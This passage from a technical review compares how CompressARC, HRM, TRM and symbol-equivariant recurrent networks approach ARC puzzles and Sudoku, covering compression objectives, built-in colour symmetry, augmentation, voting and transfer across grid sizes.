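A larger problem is that the loss doesn't include the weights. Seven ten-by-ten grids with ten colours take about 2,300 bits to write out cell by cell, and 76,000 weights can store far more. Symmetry stops the weights from simply storing the colours. The same weights process every colour, so only z can single out red, and doing so increases the loss. But a complicated rule adds nothing extra to the loss if it treats colours alike. "Keep the largest unless it has exactly 12 cells" fits all three demonstrations and fails on the test input,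 yet it adds no more to the loss than "keep the largest". Accounting for the weights would add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Liao and Gu left it out and call the omission "somewhat reckless".

CompressARC also gives reproducing the known grids more weight than keeping z short, so the quantity it minimises is only roughly a code length. Gradient descent may not find the shortest code either. The objective does give a reason to prefer rules that treat colours alike, but only a weak one in this example, and it doesn't favour simple rules in general.

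### Eighteen tables and eight directions

Liao and Gu divide z, and everything the network computes from it, into 18 arrays of different shapes, which they call a multitensor. Each array has some combination of five dimensions: example, colour, direction, height and width. Every array also has several channels, which are parallel slots for storing different things. An array with only a colour dimension can mark red as special throughout the puzzle, a fact that would be clumsy to store in a single large array with a number for every colour in every cell. An array with example and height dimensions can mark certain rows in each grid. An array with colour and direction dimensions can hold a table that pairs colours with directions.

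Five dimensions would allow 32 combinations. Liao and Gu exclude arrays that have a height or width dimension but no example dimension, because a position means little without a grid. They also exclude arrays that have no dimension besides the example. The network's layers pass information between the remaining arrays by averaging over a dimension or by copying values along it. Other layers sharpen a set of values towards a single choice, shift a grid by one cell, or carry the largest value found so far across the grid in a straight line. The whole sequence repeats four times.

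Shifting and carrying need a direction, and a layer that always shifted right would break the network's symmetry under rotation. The network therefore does both in all eight directions, four straight and four diagonal, and stores the result for each direction in its own slice of an array.

This creates an opposite problem, because the network treats the eight directions as interchangeable labels, like colours, unless something relates the slices to one another. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to reorder eight labels, but only eight of these correspond to turning or flipping a grid. For example, no turn or flip swaps left and right without moving the diagonals. With all 40,320 symmetries, "up" would be no more closely related to "down" than to "left".

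Liao and Gu added a layer to remove the surplus symmetry. It sends messages between directions through 64 linear maps, one for each ordered pair of directions. Two pairs share weights only if a turn or flip carries one onto the other, so the network can treat opposite directions differently from perpendicular ones. In *ARC AGI Without Pretraining*, a blog post on the same work, Liao and Gu explain that their general approach was to start with a fully symmetric network and break the unwanted symmetries one at a time.

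Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein (2026), in *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML*, study this kind of surplus, which they call symmetry slippage. In their simplest example, a network receives the lengths of two arrows and their dot product, which depends on the lengths and the angle between the arrows. It must predict a quantity whose sign depends on whether the second arrow points to the left or right of the first. A pair of arrows and its mirror image have the same lengths and dot product, so the network gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. Adding one feature that changes sign when the arrows are mirrored solves the problem. Hume and colleagues found slippage in nine areas of research, and such features improved the results in all nine.

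They prove that a network can have symmetries that don't follow from those of its parts, though they don't discuss CompressARC. Designing each layer carefully, as Liao and Gu did, therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has no surplus symmetry. Finding all the symmetries of a network is in general at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two diagrams of points and links are the same apart from their labels.

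CompressARC also lacks some of the symmetry it should have. The layer that sharpens values uses separate weights for rows and columns, so rotating z by 90 degrees may not produce exactly the original output rotated by 90 degrees. Liao and Gu judged that fixing this would take more work than the likely improvement justified. The lower limit on the loss therefore holds only approximately for rotations and diagonal flips, though it is unaffected for colours.

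### "Color the Boxes"

Liao and Gu closely followed the training on one puzzle, which they call "Color the Boxes". It has two demonstrations. In each input, two light blue rows and two light blue columns divide the grid into nine boxes. In the output, the middle box is magenta, the top box red, the bottom blue, the left yellow and the right green, while the corners stay black. Six colours other than black have distinct roles, so the lower limit from colours alone is log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits.

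| Training step | The network's answer for the test input |
|---|---|
| 50 | Light blue lines in the right places, and on average much the same colour everywhere else |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells tend to have similar colours |
| 200 | Patches of colour that stop at the light blue lines, with black patches in the corners |
| 350 | The right colours in the four side boxes, with ragged edges, and a trace of magenta in the middle |
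| 1,500 | The right grid, apart from occasional errors that disappear when CompressARC takes the most frequent answer |

The network reproduced the known grids almost perfectly very early in training. From then on, the KL term made up most of the loss, so much of the training went into shortening z. By the end, 14 of the 18 arrays in z carried practically no information.

Liao and Gu examined the other four arrays. Two hold the positions of the light blue lines, one for the rows of each grid and one for the columns. The third pairs four colours with four directions: blue with up, red with down, green with left and yellow with right. Each colour is paired with the direction opposite its box, which is just a convention the network learned. The fourth, which they describe in the blog post, singles out magenta and light blue, the colours of the middle box and the lines.

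This is close to how a person would describe the rule, and it is stronger evidence than a correct grid. The colour table has no example dimension, so it applies to the whole puzzle, and the network can't have used it to store a separate list of colours for each demonstration. But this evidence comes from a favourable run. In some repetitions, one of the four arrays lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the right answer. In the favourable run, the colour table nearly lost its information before recovering at about step 200, just as the right colours began to appear in the boxes.

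A second puzzle shows why z doesn't contain the whole rule. The solver must fill in the smallest rectangle around a shape, and its answer was right by step 150. Between steps 600 and 1,000, an array that appeared to mark individual cells lost most of its information, yet the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu think the weights had memorised those cells, using the arrays for rows and columns as coordinates. The loss doesn't count information stored in the weights, so moving information there lowers the loss without shortening the description.

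In a third puzzle, magenta rays extend from the centres of blue squares, and the squares must stay on top of the rays. Liao and Gu say that a person might mistakenly draw the rays over the squares on a first attempt. CompressARC had the order right from the beginning. At first, z marked the centres of the squares with small crosses, which shrank during training. Liao and Gu suggest that the network was replacing each cross with a single cell because that takes fewer bits.

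### Scores and missing abilities

CompressARC solved 34.75% of the 400 training puzzles and 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. The training puzzles are easier, and CompressARC doesn't train on them as a set, so the gap isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Accuracy on the evaluation puzzles rose from 6% after 200 steps to 15% after 500 and 21.5% after 1,500, then slipped to 20%, so longer training would probably not help much. With a thousand attempts instead of two, the evaluation score would have been 33.75%, so for about one evaluation puzzle in seven, the network produced the right grid at some point but not often enough to submit it.

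CompressARC's failures closely match the limits of its design. It can fill in missing parts of a pattern, crop a grid, connect dots with straight or diagonal lines, and move things a short way. It can't count, repeat an operation many times in a row, tell whether a shape is connected, or simulate something that moves towards a goal. In one puzzle that requires continuing a pattern from the edge of the grid to the centre, CompressARC continues it correctly for a short distance and then guesses. It seems to have inferred part of the intended rule but to be unable to keep applying it, so the failure seems to lie more in executing the rule than in inferring it.

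CompressARC can't count, so it may not be able to compare sizes either. In the made-up puzzle, the objective favours "keep the largest" only if the network can find the largest shape. If it can't, it has to use the rule that takes more bits to encode, and might well keep the red square.

It also can't rotate or reflect a shape, even though its design includes symmetry under rotations and reflections. That symmetry applies to turning the whole puzzle, whereas a rule such as "turn the shape by 90 degrees" requires moving cells within it. It fails on puzzles that match colours to other colours, for example by changing every red cell to blue and every green cell to yellow. This is probably because a table of colours against colours needs two colour dimensions, and the arrays in z have only one.

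### How much of this is due to symmetry

To compare CompressARC with a more ordinary method, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard network for processing images, under the same restrictions. For each puzzle, they started from random weights and trained it for 10,000 steps on only that puzzle's demonstrations. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

The difference between 0.75% and 20% is large, but the two methods differ in almost every way. The U-Net has no compression objective and none of the special layers. It also scored zero on every puzzle whose input and output differ in size, because Liao and Gu skipped those. When they randomly transformed its input grids and reversed the transformation on the outputs, its score on the training puzzles dropped from 2.5% to 1%. This could mean that data augmentation is a poor substitute for built-in symmetry, but a later experiment suggests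 otherwise.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, trained two larger networks from scratch on one puzzle at a time. VARC, the image-based network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, has 18 million weights, and TRM, a recurrent network, has 7 million. Neither had colour symmetry built in. Both trained on the original puzzle and up to 1,000 recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies, and their final answers were chosen by a vote among their answers to the different versions.

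| Network, trained on one puzzle at a time | How it handles recolouring | Evaluation puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | not at all | 0.75% |
| TRM | transformed copies | 19.63% |
| CompressARC | built-in symmetry | 20% |
| VARC | transformed copies | 35.50% |

So a network without built-in colour symmetry can learn from a single puzzle and do better than CompressARC, but it needs a lot of repetition. With 1,000 copies, VARC scored 16.13% after training on about 15,000 examples per puzzle and 35.50% after about 300,000. TRM's score rose from 1.87% to 19.63%. With the smaller number of examples, VARC did better on 50 copies than on 1,000 because it saw each copy more often. The U-Net may have done worse with augmentation for the same reason. Each score comes from a single run, but these differences are too large to be chance. The better VARC result took half an hour per puzzle on a data-centre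 processor and used more than 200 times as many weights as CompressARC. Built-in symmetry may therefore reduce the weights and computation needed, but this comparison can't establish that because the networks differ in so many other ways.

A more informative test would remove the symmetry from CompressARC, for instance by giving each colour its own weights, and leave everything else unchanged. Liao and Gu didn't report such a test. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one for a different system. Adding symmetry between symbols to a version of TRM with matched settings raised its score from 32.3% to 45.3%.

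Several other features of CompressARC could account for part of its success. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to guide their design of the layers, and they think particular layers are responsible for particular abilities. Their knowledge of ARC carries over from one puzzle to the next, even though no weights do. They also exempt black from the colour symmetry, so the network can treat it as the background without using any bits. The answer can contain only colours that appear in the puzzle.

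A fixed procedure often sets the size of the answer too. If every demonstration's output is the same size as its input, CompressARC makes the answer the same size as the test input. Otherwise, if all the outputs are the same size, it uses that size. The network determines the size only when neither pattern holds. These are sensible assumptions that most people would make, but they come from Liao and Gu rather than from compression or symmetry.

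### The same symmetry with different assumptions

Do, Ahn and colleagues at Boston University deliberately varied such assumptions in *From Priors to Predictions* (2025) to try to explain why people give different answers to the same ARC puzzle. They used a graph neural network, which represents a grid as a set of nodes and passes information along links between some of them. Their network is equivariant to shifting, turning and flipping the grid, but not to recolouring, since each colour has its own input. They trained it from scratch on two to six demonstrations of one puzzle.

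The experiments varied whether a node in the graph stood for a single cell or a whole connected region, what information it carried, and which nodes were linked. With one node per cell and links to all eight neighbours, the network solved 9 of 75 puzzles, all with local rules such as shifting or expanding something.

In one puzzle, which resembles the choice between "keep the largest" and "keep the red one", every coloured region with fewer than three cells must turn green. Do and colleagues represented each region as an unlinked node containing its colour and size, and the network learned the right rule from four demonstrations in 120 rounds of training. When they removed the size and left only the colour, the network never found the right answer, however they linked the nodes. It sometimes turned only the blue regions green, and sometimes the blue and grey ones, but never the orange one.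 People commonly make both mistakes.

The network learned a rule about size when it had access to size, and a rule about colour when it didn't. Its built-in symmetry and the demonstrations were the same in both cases, so they don't explain the difference. This doesn't show that people who make these mistakes overlook size in the same way. The human-like errors were most common when the training graphs and the test graph differed in how densely they were linked, and it isn't obvious what that would correspond to in a person.

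In another puzzle, the solver has to complete a pinwheel by rotating a repeated shape and colouring the new part red. When the network's graph linked every cell to every other cell, the network gave the right answer. When the graph linked only horizontal and vertical neighbours, the network produced a mirror image, a common human error. An automatic search chose these graphs by trying different ones and keeping those whose output on the test input came closest to a given human answer. The network never trained on that answer, but the search used it, so the result shows only that some set of assumptions leads to each answer, not that a network could pick the right assumptions from the demonstrations. Even the correct pinwheel may not come from the intended rule. Do and colleagues think the network found an axis of symmetry and coloured cells accordingly, without rotating anything.

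## HRM and TRM: small recurrent networks trained on augmented puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, don't have colour symmetry built into their design as CompressARC does. Like CompressARC, they start from random weights, but they train on hundreds of puzzles at once, using about 1,000 recoloured, rotated, reflected or shifted copies of each.

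*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that HRM, which has 27 million weights, solved 40.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design to produce TRM, which has 7 million weights and solved 44.6% of the same puzzles. On the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, HRM scored 5.0% and TRM 7.8%. All these scores allow two attempts. A much larger language model of the time, o3-mini-high, scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

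### One small network, applied hundreds of times

A recurrent network takes its own earlier results as input, so a few layers can carry out a long computation. While TRM works on a grid, it keeps two sets of numbers: y, which encodes its current answer, and z, which works like scratch paper. If x is the encoded input, one round consists of two kinds of update:

z ← net(x + y + z), six times

y ← net(y + z), once

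The same two-layer network performs both updates. After three rounds, TRM reads an answer off y. During training, it compares this answer with the correct grid, adjusts its weights, and continues from the current y and z for another three rounds. It can complete up to 16 of these three-round blocks per grid, so the network may run 3 × 7 × 16 = 336 times. This is called deep supervision, because the network gets feedback at intermediate steps as well as at the end. TRM also learns to estimate whether its current answer is right, and during training it moves on to another example when the estimate is favourable.

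HRM uses two separate four-layer networks, a fast one for z and a slow one for y. Wang and colleagues modelled this on fast and slow processes in the brain, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found the comparison with the brain unnecessary. On a set of very hard Sudokus, a single network scored 87.4%, compared with 82.4% for two. Two-layer networks also did better than four-layer ones, probably because the larger networks overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

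### A vector for every copy

HRM and TRM have to produce each output grid from one input grid and a learned vector of 512 numbers. They never receive a puzzle's demonstrations as a set. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that each vector belongs to an identifier, a code for the puzzle and the transformation that produced this copy of it. Training adjusts the vectors along with the weights.

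In the made-up puzzle from the first section, each of the three demonstrations becomes a separate training example with the same identifier. In one, the network receives the red square, the blue bar and the green dot, and must return only the red square. Later, the network receives the test input with the same identifier but without the demonstrations, so it can use only what training has stored in the vector and the weights.

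Each copy needs its own vector because some rules depend on particular colours. If a copy swaps red and green, "keep the red one" becomes "keep the green one". With one vector for both copies, the network could get the same input twice with different correct answers and no way to distinguish the two cases. Separate vectors prevent this but take up a lot of space. HRM and TRM train on 960 puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, so 1,000 copies of each would require about 490 million numbers, 70 times the 7 million weights usually quoted for TRM.

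The 960 puzzles are the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, 160 from ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation puzzles the networks are scored on. For the evaluation puzzles, training includes the demonstrations but not the test outputs. The method is therefore a form of test-time training on all the evaluation puzzles together. HRM solves 1,000 transformed versions of each test input, undoes the transformation in each answer, and submits the two most common grids.

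### What a score of zero shows

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to check the model's scores. With the correct identifiers and 1,000 votes, its most common answer was right for 40.00% of the 400 evaluation puzzles. The score fell to zero when they replaced every identifier with the same blank one, and also when they gave each puzzle a random identifier belonging to something else.

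This result follows from TRM's design and doesn't show that the network has memorised the puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the puzzle's vector is the only channel from the demonstrations to the test input. Replacing it is like giving a person the test input and hiding the demonstrations. With the vector replaced, a network would score zero whether it had inferred all 400 intended rules or learned 400 shortcuts.

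Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesize that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a stored program for the puzzle, which the shared network then runs. This fits the result. They also write that the identifiers used for evaluation don't overlap with those used for training. This could mislead, because TRM's training includes the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations under those identifiers and leaves out only the test outputs.

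TRM can't have memorised the test outputs, because they are missing from training. When it draws the right grid, it must have learned some rule that works on at least one new input, though the rule could still be a shortcut. If TRM applied another puzzle's rule when given that puzzle's identifier, this would support the idea of a stored program, but Roye-Azar and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether it did.

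There is some evidence that such a network's shared weights can help solve puzzles they weren't trained on. VARC, the image-based network from the previous section, also learns a vector for each puzzle. When Deliège and colleagues trained only this vector on each new puzzle's demonstrations and froze the other weights, VARC solved more than 13% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles with a single attempt. They caution that some of these puzzles may resemble ones in the training set.

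The zero result does show a practical limitation. A person can start working on a new ARC puzzle immediately, whereas HRM and TRM must first be trained on its demonstrations.

### Training on the evaluation puzzles alone

ARC Prize tested whether HRM's score comes from general knowledge of ARC, gained from the 560 other puzzles in its training set, or from what it learns from the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation puzzles. When trained only on those demonstrations, HRM still solved 31% of the evaluation puzzles, compared with 41% when trained on the full set.

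ARC Prize attributed most of HRM's score to "memorizing solutions" to the puzzles on which it is scored. ARC Prize means by this that training encodes a program for each puzzle in the network, as it does in CompressARC. The word "memorizing" is confusing, since HRM never sees the test outputs. In a later review, ARC Prize described TRM similarly, as a network whose weights come to represent a program that solves the task.

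Training on one evaluation puzzle could still help the network solve the others, because it uses the same weights for all 400. ARC Prize guessed that training HRM on one puzzle at a time would lower its score to about CompressARC's. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck later trained TRM this way, and it scored about 20%, about the same as CompressARC. So a network of this type seems to get about half its score from a puzzle's own demonstrations and their transformed copies, and the rest from training on other puzzles. This is a rough estimate because it combines results from HRM and TRM.

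The extra puzzles might help by teaching the network to perform operations that many puzzles need, such as moving or copying an object, or by teaching it which rules puzzle designers tend to choose. The second would matter more for finding the intended rule, but the scores don't separate the two effects.

### How much the repetition contributes

ARC Prize also replaced HRM's pair of networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. Repeatedly correcting the answer made a larger difference. Allowing one correction during training instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes in all doubled it.

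Most of this benefit comes from using multiple passes during training. A version of HRM that trained with up to 16 passes but used only one to answer scored over 15 points higher than a version that used one pass throughout. TRM shows a similar pattern. Roye-Azar and colleagues recorded its answers after each recursion step and took a vote across the 1,000 augmented versions of each puzzle. TRM's accuracy was 38.25% after the first step, 40.38% after the second and 40.50% after the fourth. Running it for more steps than in training made no difference.

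Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained HRM and TRM alongside a single-pass transformer. They also built their own 13.6-million-weight network, which limits how much each update can change the internal state.

| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudokus | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass transformer | 33.50% | 1.67% | 18.30% | 8.00% |
| HRM | 40.30% | 4.17% | 50.00% | 71.10% |
| TRM | 44.60% | 2.50% | 87.40% | 80.00% |
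| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | 59.50% | 11.67% | 98.41% | 84.70% |

Recurrence greatly improves performance on Sudokus and mazes but helps much less on ARC. The distinction between inducing a rule and executing it may explain why. The rules of Sudoku are the same for every puzzle, so a network that has learned them only has to execute them, which takes many steps. Each ARC puzzle has a new rule, but HRM and TRM have already learned it, well or badly, before they receive the test input. Repetition at that point can only help them carry it out. Wang and colleagues likewise found that extra computing time at test time did little for ARC, which they attributed to the puzzles needing only a few transformations.

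The size of the effect on ARC is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' own single-pass transformer scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1, well below the 33.50% in the table. The retrained TRM did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than Jolicoeur-Martineau's original, but there are only 120 puzzles, so 2.50% is three puzzles. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their own network on ARC for 300,000 passes through the data, three times as many as Jolicoeur-Martineau used, so its lead can't be attributed entirely to its design.

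The two-level structure that gave HRM its name seems to matter little. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that separate fast and slow networks did slightly better than a shared one on some tasks and worse on others, including ARC-AGI-1. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged y and z into one state, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. Their network scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

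Two studies from 2026 examined HRM's internal workings, mostly on Sudokus. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that its answer to a hard Sudoku usually stays wrong for many steps and then becomes right all at once. HRM could also fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. They argue that HRM guesses, because its internal state settles at the first stable point it reaches, whether or not that point is a solution. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe gradual refinement instead. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Rodrigues and Kang averaged over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu's curves are also smooth when averaged.

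Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on HRM's internal state. On ARC-AGI-2, one probe predicted with 97.2% accuracy whether a cell's colour would change, and another predicted its output colour with 88.6% accuracy. On Sudokus and mazes, removing the directions the probes had found affected HRM's answers no more than removing random directions. They didn't repeat that test on ARC. Neither study establishes which rule HRM applies to an ARC puzzle.

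### What the copies teach

The transformed copies train a network that has no built-in colour symmetry to perform the same operation in many colours and orientations. ARC Prize found that HRM did almost as well with 300 copies of each puzzle as with 1,000, and came within 4% of its best score with only 30.

Transformed copies of a puzzle are useful only if the transformation preserves the rule, as an error in TRM's maze training shows. The task is to mark a shortest path from start to goal. Many mazes have several, and the program that generated the data chose among them by a fixed convention, such as preferring one direction over another. TRM's code made extra training examples by turning or flipping a maze together with its marked path. The transformed path was still a shortest path, but often not the one the convention would have picked. Glass and colleagues found that TRM solved 84.6%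 of the test mazes without these copies and 11.7% with them. When they reapplied the convention to each transformed maze, TRM's best score was about 94.5%.

The convention lacks the symmetry, much as the rule "keep the red one" lacks symmetry under recolouring. All the mazes share one vector, so TRM's input did not indicate which convention a particular copy followed. On ARC, every copy has its own vector, so the copies don't contradict one another in this way.

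Giving each copy of a puzzle its own vector might also affect which rule the network learns. To learn "keep the red one" from the made-up puzzle, the network has to store a different colour in the vector of each recoloured copy. "Keep the largest" is the same in every copy, so all the copies train the shared weights in the same direction. This could bias TRM toward the size rule, as the two-bit penalty does for CompressARC. But the bias would depend on how easily the network can compare sizes, and none of these studies tested for it.

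### What voting repairs

TRM scored 29.25% when Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it only the original version of each test input and accepted its single answer. Voting over 1,000 versions of each input raised the score to 40.00%, a net gain of 43 puzzles. One pass takes little compute, about 32 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

This gain shows how incomplete TRM's symmetry is. In the notation of the first section, each vote is the grid

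g⁻¹A(gD, gx)

where g transforms the puzzle and g⁻¹ undoes the transformation. For a symmetric learner, every vote would be the same grid, A(D, x), and counting votes would change nothing. TRM's votes differ, even though it has trained on all 1,000 copies. Some of the differences may come from the vectors, each of which training has to fit to just a few demonstrations.

HRM has the same weakness on Sudoku, where the digits are interchangeable labels like ARC's colours. Its training included puzzles with permuted digits, yet Ren and Liu found that it can fail on a puzzle but solve a relabelled version of it. Voting over its answers to nine relabelled versions raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%.

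ARC Prize, however, found that the number of votes made little difference to HRM's ARC score, especially when it had trained on many copies. ARC Prize counted two attempts, while Roye-Azar and colleagues counted one and compared 1,000 votes with no voting. Both findings could be right if a few dozen votes provide most of the benefit.

Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 versions lead to the correct grid and the other 700 lead to many different wrong grids, none more than 50 times. The correct grid wins the vote, even though a single pass would probably be wrong. This is typical when a network has found the right rule but makes scattered mistakes in applying it.

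Voting doesn't correct a shortcut that the network applies consistently. Recolouring or turning the made-up puzzle leaves the surviving shape both the largest and the only one of its colour. If TRM has learned to choose by colour, it will keep the small red square in every version, and the vote will be unanimous and wrong. If it chooses by colour in 700 versions and by size in 300, the red square comes first and the blue rectangle second. TRM would then pass with two attempts, even though it followed the wrong rule in most versions.

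## Symbol-equivariant networks on Sudoku and ARC

TRM's answers can change when a puzzle's colours change, even after training on 1,000 copies of the puzzle, and voting only partly corrects this. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues built symmetry under such changes into a network of the same general type. It has 2 million weights, compared with TRM's 7 million and HRM's 27 million.

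Researchers tested a symbol-equivariant network on Sudokus, ARC puzzles and mazes. Sudoku is useful for studying rule learning because its rule treats all digits alike and applies to grids of several sizes. Researchers can train a network on one size and check whether what it learned also works on another.

### A sheet for every digit

HRM and TRM learn a separate vector for each symbol. The vectors for 3 and 7 are unrelated at the start of training, so the network has to learn from relabelled copies of the training puzzles that the two symbols are interchangeable.

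Freinschlag and colleagues' network represents a Sudoku like a stack of transparent sheets, one per digit. The sheet for 3 has a mark in every cell that contains a 3, and the other digits' sheets work the same way. The marks are identical because all ordinary symbols share one learned vector. Unmarked cells hold zeros. "Empty" has its own sheet and its own vector because an empty cell isn't interchangeable with a digit.

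The network processes the sheets with attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information. Attention gives each item a weighted average of information from all the items, with weights that depend on what the items contain. Each layer has three steps:

1. On each sheet separately, attention combines information from different cells. This could register, for example, that a row already contains a 3.
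2. In each cell separately, attention combines information from different sheets. This could register that only one digit is still possible there.
3. A small network processes each cell of each sheet on its own.

At the end, the network computes one number for every cell on every sheet. It then fills each cell with the digit whose sheet has the highest number there.

Now suppose we swap all the 3s and 7s in the puzzle. This only swaps two sheets in the stack. Steps 1 and 3 use the same weights on every sheet, so their results swap places too. Step 2 mixes the sheets. If h_k is the vector in some cell on sheet k, attention adds this to it:

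Σ_j a(h_k, h_j) v(h_j)

Here j runs over all the sheets, v is a learned function, and the weight a depends on the contents of the vectors but not on which digit a sheet stands for. The sum has the same terms in any order, so swapping two sheets only swaps their results. If the network's starting state is the same on every sheet, each step preserves the swap, so swapping the 3s and 7s in the puzzle swaps them in the answer. This is the equation f(gx) = g f(x) from the first section, and it holds for every permutation of the digits and every setting of the network's weights.

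By the same argument, step 1 treats all cells as interchangeable. With that alone, the network could not solve Sudoku, because the rule depends on which cells share a row, so it also receives each cell's position, as HRM and TRM do.

The sheets make the network slower. With I cells and K symbols, ordinary attention makes about I² comparisons, while this network makes about I²K + K²I. A 9×9 Sudoku with nine digit sheets therefore takes 65,610 comparisons instead of 6,561. A full-sized ARC grid, with 900 cells and ten colours, also takes about ten times as many as with ordinary attention. Memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols. The network's small size makes up for some of this, but the design would be impractical with a very large set of symbols, such as the words of a language.

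### How much symmetry helps on 9×9 Sudokus

All three networks trained on 1,000 very hard 9×9 Sudokus, with 1,000 transformed copies of each. On 422,786 test puzzles, the symbol-equivariant network solved 93.73%, TRM 71.94% and HRM 63.53%. The 87.4% in the previous section is for a version of TRM that can't run on other grid sizes because its weights are fitted to the 81 cells. Jolicoeur-Martineau had measured 74.7% for a version that uses attention instead.

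Symmetry probably accounts for only part of the 22-point lead over TRM. Freinschlag and colleagues also varied the training settings, including whether training on a puzzle stops at random or when the network estimates that its answer is right. They also varied whether the network receives a cell's position as a row and a column or as a place in one long line of cells.

| Network | Settings | Sudokus solved |
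|---|---|---|
| TRM | its own | 71.9% |
| TRM | its own, but random stopping | 79.4% |
| TRM | the symbol-equivariant network's | 0% |
| Symbol-equivariant | its own | 93.7% |
| Symbol-equivariant | its own, but one-dimensional positions | 95.4% |
| Symbol-equivariant | TRM's, with random stopping | 68.4% |
| Same design, but a separate vector for each digit | its own | 89.7% |

The last row comes close to removing only the symmetry, the experiment that would have been informative for CompressARC. The score drops by four points. This may understate the value of symmetry, because the sheets still share all their other weights, so the network can learn to treat the digits almost alike. But much of the lead over TRM must come from the sheets themselves, the attention between them, or the settings. Neither network's settings give a neutral comparison, because the symbol-equivariant network did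 worse than TRM with TRM's settings, and TRM didn't work at all with the symbol-equivariant network's.

Most of the puzzles that the symbol-equivariant network fails to solve seem to need more computation rather than a different rule. The network normally corrects its answer over 16 blocks of computation. When Freinschlag and colleagues ran it for 128 blocks, it solved 98.84% of the puzzles, while TRM solved 79.78%. With only four blocks, it solved 77.31%, more than TRM did with 16.

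A network without built-in symmetry can also do well on 9×9 Sudokus. Ren and Liu raised HRM's score from 55.0% to 96.9% by adding easier training puzzles and voting over relabelled puzzles and several saved versions of the network. According to Glass and colleagues, the best of TRM's successors has reached 99.90%.

### From 9×9 to other sizes

Freinschlag and colleagues then tested the networks on other grid sizes without further training. The table gives the share of puzzles solved and, in brackets, the share of empty cells filled correctly.

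| Grid | HRM | TRM | Symbol-equivariant network | Cells right by picking any digit at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0% (29.19%) | 0% (45.88%) | 95.46% (99.15%) | 25% |
| 9×9 | 63.53% (86.11%) | 71.94% (89.80%) | 93.73% (97.58%) | 11.1% |
| 16×16 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% (51.95%) | 6.25% |
| 25×25 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% (31.49%) | 4% |

HRM and TRM can't run on the larger grids because they have no vectors for the symbols 10 and above. The symbol-equivariant network can run on them just by adding more sheets, which use the same weights.

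HRM and TRM solve none of the 4×4 grids, even though they have all the vectors they need. Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that the two networks "did not learn the intrinsic Sudoku rules". That may be true, but the 4×4 test is weak evidence for it, because changing the grid size affects more than the rule.

HRM and TRM receive the grid as a single line of cells, with one-dimensional positions. The cell directly below another is nine places further along in a 9×9 grid but four places further in a 4×4 grid, where moving nine places leads two rows down and one column to the right. A network that had learned "no digit may repeat in a column", and found columns by counting in nines, would therefore compare the wrong cells in a 4×4 grid. The symbol-equivariant network receives two-dimensional positions, so "one row down, same column" means the same thing at every size. Testing TRM with two-dimensional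 positions, or the symbol-equivariant network with one-dimensional ones, on 4×4 grids would help separate the effects of digit symmetry and position. Freinschlag and colleagues trained both, but don't report how either did on 4×4 grids.

The number of digits changes too. HRM and TRM can still answer with any digit from 1 to 9, and every row they trained on needed all nine. The symbol-equivariant network can run with sheets for only four digits, so it can't answer with the other five.

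The training puzzles also don't determine the rule for a smaller grid. They are all 9×9, with 3×3 boxes that must contain each digit once, and nothing in them indicates that the boxes in a 4×4 grid are 2×2. A person who had seen only solved 9×9 puzzles would have to guess this, though the guess is natural. Two-dimensional positions don't provide this information either. The symbol-equivariant network may have learned about boxes in a way that carries over, or rows and columns may be enough to solve most 4×4 puzzles.

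A network may also fail at one grid size despite knowing the rule. Freinschlag and colleagues gave the same kinds of puzzles to GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from 2025 that had probably encountered Sudoku in its training text. It solved every 4×4 puzzle but only 21.67% of the 9×9 ones, and gave no usable answers on larger grids. The symbol-equivariant network also scored zero on 16×16 grids, so if a zero showed that a network hadn't learned the rules, it would count against both networks.

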